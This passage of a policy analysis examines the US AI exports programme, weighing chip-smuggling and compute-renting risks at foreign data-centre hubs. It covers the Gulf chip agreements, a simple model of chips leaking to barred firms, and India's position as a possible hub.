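The terms also favour hardware with at least 51% American content, measured by where the manufacturing value comes from. A server with a processor from Taiwan and memory from South Korea might not reach that threshold. However, the department can waive the threshold and says that missing it doesn't automatically disqualify a proposal.

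Not every package involves shipping chips. Salesforce's consortium sells AI agents that run on the company's own cloud platform, so a foreign customer could use them without any new hardware in its country. A successful programme could therefore earn American companies a lot of money without creating many hubs.

On 30 November the department opened a second route for consortia that already have a particular deal in mind. These "on-demand" groups need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

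### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Before the first applications were due, Winter-Levy and Tawil accepted the programme's purpose but criticised its design in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They feared most of the sales credited to it would be ones American companies were going to make anyway. The first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already buy from American suppliers.

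Winter-Levy and Tawil faulted the call for proposals because it named no priority countries and explained its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words, so companies had to guess which markets mattered to the US government. They wanted officials to publish a list of large, strategically important countries at risk of depending on Chinese suppliers, and each applicant to name the obstacle blocking its deal and explain how government help would remove it. In return for support, sellers would have to verify their customers and guard against smuggling.

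They also worried that an official US government package might put buyers off. France hosted its national health data on Microsoft's cloud but moved it to a French supplier after years of controversy over whether the US government could get access. The programme may appeal least to governments that fear dependence on the United States, but it could make the most difference with them because they are also the most likely to consider Chinese offers.

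The programme's defenders make a broader case. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that strict and consistent security rules can prevent diversion while exports spread American standards. The *Washington Examiner* article concedes that American export promotion has a "checkered record" and has too often served well-connected companies. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* credits the administration with creating the programme but warns that dismissing partners' wishes to regulate and tax technology could push them towards China.

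The programme's terms address part of the criticism. Under the call for proposals, an application is stronger if a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, and American help could change the decision. The on-demand route should also suit customers who don't want a full stack. But officials can still approve a package for any market, so the critics' main complaint stands. The first contracts will be better evidence than the list of consortia. A sale to a Japanese bank would probably have happened without the programme, whereas a sale to an Indonesian ministry that had a Huawei offer might not have.

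### The case against

Diversion and renting are the best-documented ways hubs weaken the controls. Megaspeed imported its chips into Southeast Asia before about 50,000 of them went missing from Nvidia's count. The White House science adviser says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. In both cases the hardware first went to countries where an ordinary buyer needed no licence.

Critics also object to computing power leaving the United States. Senate Democrats said that the 2025 deals with Gulf countries would deprive American developers of scarce chips, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. The Cipher Brief reported warnings that the world's biggest data centres could end up in the Middle East. So far this has not happened, as 72% of AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States. But while chips are scarce, exporting them to the Gulf makes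 American buyers wait longer.

Some critics would sell access to chips instead of the chips themselves. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* proposes renting foreigners chips in American data centres, which it says could bring at least as much economic benefit with less risk. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* offers a compromise, recommending cloud services run by American companies, in the customer's country or elsewhere, over sales of hardware alone. An American operator with a worldwide business has more to lose from a smuggling scandal than a small local dealer, but it may still rent to a reseller whose customers it doesn't know.

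Hosting can also give the host leverage over Washington. A foreign government can delay a power connection, raise a tax or refuse an inspector, although it can't make Blackwell chips itself. The balance of leverage depends on how quickly each side could replace what the other provides. An American company with one small site abroad could move its customers elsewhere within weeks, but one with a tenth of its computing power in a single country could not, and it would probably lobby in Washington for whatever kept that country's government content.

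### What hub countries want

Hub governments have their own reasons to distrust this arrangement. India complained of unequal treatment under the AI Diffusion Rule, and Malaysian companies can now make a similar complaint about the licence exemption for American companies.

The exports programme raises a different difficulty for Southeast Asia. Wen, writing in Singapore, attributed part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality. The programme bars consortia from using Chinese-owned local partners, which makes it a poor fit for a country where about a third of data-centre capacity has Chinese owners or tenants. An Indian company would find that condition easier to meet.

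In exceptional cases, the programme lets a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" provide the models or the largest share of the hardware and cloud services in a package for its own country. Reliance might therefore host a package for India that runs Sarvam's models on American chips. This would give India more control than renting from Google, though the chips would still need American approval.

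Hub countries also fear that Washington will cut off supply after they have built systems that depend on it, and in June 2026 they saw how suddenly that could happen. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Lawfare reports that the government restored access 18 days later.

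In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a tech industry source warned of "downstream consequences" for the exports programme. The order covered models rather than chips, but an Indian hospital that had built its software on one of those models would still have lost the service. A customer that buys all five layers from American companies is more exposed than one that buys only the chips, because a single decision in Washington could cut off all five at once.

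Lawfare expects this instability to continue for some time. It argues that the same companies that keep America ahead now lose billions of dollars in sales because of export controls, so the government swings between strict and lax rules. It therefore makes sense for a hub to hedge. Bhandari expects India to do so, and Indian officials already had a reason to after Microsoft's service to Nayara was interrupted in 2025.

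Technology can ease some worries about sovereignty. CNAS (2026) recommends confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, so that a foreign cloud company can't read it. It costs more, and CNAS suggests the exports programme could help pay the difference. But confidential computing can't keep the service running if Washington orders the company to stop.

### The Gulf agreements

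The Gulf states are the best available test of these arguments because Washington negotiated with them individually. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States announced deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that could have involved more than a million advanced chips, according to CFR. Approvals came slowly. The first, in October 2025, covered several billion dollars of Nvidia chips for the Emirates, which had promised to invest a similar amount in the United States, according to investingLive's *US approves Nvidia AI chip sales to UAE in first deal* (2025).

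On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300 chips for G42 and Humain, state-backed AI companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia respectively (Soliman, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2026). It is unclear from published accounts whether that limit applied to each company or to both together. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the approval as enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, which is consistent with 35,000 chips each. Even with that many, each company would have less than a tenth of the chips in a one-gigawatt campus.

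Qatar reached its own deal a year later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets a limit of 300,000 chips through 2028, including 200,000 for American companies' data centres in Qatar.

| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the national company wanted | 100,000 chips a year | 600,000 over three years | Not published |
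| What Washington approved | Up to 35,000 in November 2025, then licence-free purchases for some buyers from July 2026 | Up to 35,000 in November 2025 | Up to 100,000 for the national company and 200,000 for American ones |
| Known deliveries to the national company | A "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026 | Some by December 2025 | None reported yet |
| Safeguards | Security and reporting conditions on the 2025 licences | The same | Checks on physical access, remote access and customers, with BIS monitoring |

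In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of group D and into A:5, alongside India and many American allies. Just Security concluded that the Emirati government and G42 now had almost unlimited access to advanced chips. Other accounts make the change sound narrower. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that only the government and approved companies could buy without a licence, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) also refers to "certain UAE parties".

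BIS's reasons for easing controls on the UAE included Emirati cooperation against Iran. The agency also suggested that having an export control officer in the country and working closely with local authorities reduced the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Yet a source had told Reuters that organised smuggling to China ran through Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates. Within five months, Washington had relaxed the rules for the Emirates and tightened them for Malaysia and Singapore. Diversion risk alone can't explain that difference, and Malaysian or Singaporean officials could reasonably conclude that Washington gives more weight to wars and investments than to preventing diversion.

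Washington gained something from these negotiations. Just Security reports that US officials pressed the Emirates to keep their investment promises before authorising sales, and attached security conditions to the licences. But when BIS relaxed the rules in July, the Emirates appear to have made no new security commitments or visible concessions over China or Russia. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which could make the company easier to supervise.

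According to the article, the November 2025 approvals came after the Emirati national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture that the Trump and Witkoff families had founded. That sequence makes it harder for Washington to persuade other countries that its decisions depend on security, though it doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals.

Since November, the control on renting has applied to data centres "wherever located", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so a large Chinese tenant in Abu Dhabi again triggers a licence requirement. This makes partly out of date Just Security's warning in August that ending individual licences would also end the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. The conditions that let American officials check on other customers may not have returned.

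War has slowed the Gulf's plans more than regulation has. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates, and in August Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the Emirates, slightly less than in the United States. The article estimates that a six-month delay, higher building costs and war insurance would probably push returns in the Emirates below American ones.

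The Gulf agreements don't yet show whether supervised hubs prevent diversion, because too few chips have arrived and no one has published an audit. They do show that Washington can get money and promises in exchange for chips, and that it may later drop the licence conditions that made a deal safer.

### A rough model of what leaks

Suppose the United States allows V chips into a hub. Smugglers divert a share d of them, and data centres rent a share r of the rest to "barred firms", meaning companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. The barred firms then gain the use of this many chips:

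V × (d + (1 − d) × r)

If V is 100,000, d is 2% and r is 20%, smugglers divert 2,000 chips and data centres rent out 20% of the remaining 98,000, or 19,600. Barred firms get access to 21,600 chips, about 91% of them rented, because the example assumes much more renting than smuggling. Raising r by one percentage point adds 980 chips and raising d by one point adds 800, so renting and smuggling would contribute similar numbers if they were equally common.

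A diversion rate of 2% may be too low for an average hub. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips in China make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, and another 18% is in countries other than the United States and China. If nearly all the smuggled chips passed through those countries, about 14% of the computing power sent there (3 of every 21 units) went on to China. Epoch AI's range for smuggling implies a rate of about 7% to 29%. Some chips went to China straight from the United States, so the average for hubs is somewhat lower.

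The nearest thing to a measurement of renting is Garcia Herrero's figure of 32% for Chinese-linked data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia. It is only a rough guide to r because it includes ordinary servers. The table shows what different rates would mean for 100,000 chips.

| Case | d | r | Chips that barred firms can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 20% | 21,600 |
| Low diversion, very few barred tenants | 2% | 1% | 2,980 |
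| Average diversion, very few barred tenants | 14% | 1% | 14,860 |
| Average diversion, some barred tenants | 14% | 20% | 31,200 |
| Average diversion, Southeast Asian share of Chinese tenants | 14% | 32% | 41,520 |

Even the smallest result, 2,980 chips, would be enough for one of the largest training runs that Unemployment Labs examined. It estimated that Chinese developers used between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips for each run. A hub with a good record can still matter if V is big enough. Qatar's limit is 300,000 chips, so a 1% leak would release 3,000.

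The new limit on renting should lower r, but the size of the drop depends on how operators spread the chips across data centres. A data centre can rent barred firms up to 12 million TPP without a licence, which is about 300 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks. If all 100,000 chips are in one data centre, that is 0.3% of them. If they are split evenly among fifty unconnected data centres, each could rent out 300, for a total of 15,000, or 15%. A few giant campuses are therefore safer in this respect than many small sites, provided the operators obey the rule.

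The model also needs to allow for what happens if Washington refuses. Let p be the chance that Chinese suppliers fill the order instead, q the computing power they deliver as a share of what the American chips would have provided, and s the share of it that barred firms could use. The net gain to barred firms from an American sale is then:

V × (d + (1 − d) × r − p × q × s)

With p at 50%, q at 10% and s at 50%, the figure in the starting example falls only from 21,600 chips to 19,100, and even that may overstate the reduction. While Chinese chips are scarce, any chip that Huawei sends to a hub is one that Chinese developers can't use at home, so refusal adds nothing to the total.

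The result could reverse if Chinese factories had chips to spare. If they could match the whole American order, q would be 100% and, with the other values unchanged, barred firms would have 3,400 fewer chips after an American sale than after a refusal. Much of the disagreement about hubs is therefore about how long China's chip shortage will last. People who expect it to end by 2030 have more reason to win customers now, even risky ones, than people who expect it to continue.

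Only V is public, and only when Washington announces a limit, as it did for Qatar. BIS will learn something about r from licence applications, but not about tenants whom operators hide or fail to identify. No one has measured d for any country, and p is a guess about future politics. Huawei's output gives a reasonable idea of q for the next two or three years. The model also leaves out revenue, alliances and technical standards, which are much of what supporters hope to gain.

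### How India compares

India should have a lower r than Malaysia, because few Chinese technology companies operate there and the largest new campuses are mainly for American companies and Indian users. India's r should also be lower than the Gulf's, since Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate in the Emirates. If Chinese and Russian tenants together rented only 1% of the chips in India, almost all of barred firms' gains would come from diversion.

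India's weakness is in d. It has no equivalent of Malaysia's export permits, BIS may never learn of an ordinary sale to an Indian company, and Indian law allows some sales to Russia that American law forbids.

The 2024 shipments to Russia show how much one buyer can weaken the controls. At least 834 of the servers Shreya sent to Russia were listed as originating in Malaysia. If they all came from the 1,407 Dell XE9680s that India imported from Malaysia that spring and summer, the diversion rate for that model was at least 59%. This rate is a poor guide to India's future imports, most of which will probably go to large companies with their own data centres.

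A more realistic calculation separates the buyers. Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 chips go to big campuses that lose 0.1% of them, and 10,000 go through small dealers who lose 20%. The campuses would lose 90 chips and the dealers 2,000, for an overall rate of about 2%. These numbers are invented, but if real losses follow a similar pattern, Indian officials should look first at the small dealers. Inspectors would find very little at Microsoft's site in Hyderabad, while requiring export permits and checking resellers better could prevent most of the loss.

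The Gulf's buyers are easier to supervise in this respect because a handful of state-backed companies and American cloud providers will receive most of the chips, under agreements that named G42, Humain and Qatar's QAI. India has many private dealers and no negotiated limit, inspection programme or customer checks to match Qatar's. But India's data centres are not under missile attack, and no single Indian buyer is as close to the state as G42 is.

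Refusing to sell AI chips to India would be unlikely to drive it to China, because India distrusts Chinese suppliers of critical equipment and would struggle to get enough chips from Huawei anyway. The stronger reason to supply India is that doing so would create leverage. India largely ignored American and European envoys when they complained about exports to Russia in 2024, but it had few AI data centres to lose then. An Indian government that wants the successors to Nvidia's Blackwell chips for data centres in Jamnagar and Visakhapatnam would have more reason to listen, especially if the next complaint concerned a small dealer rather than India's relations with Russia.
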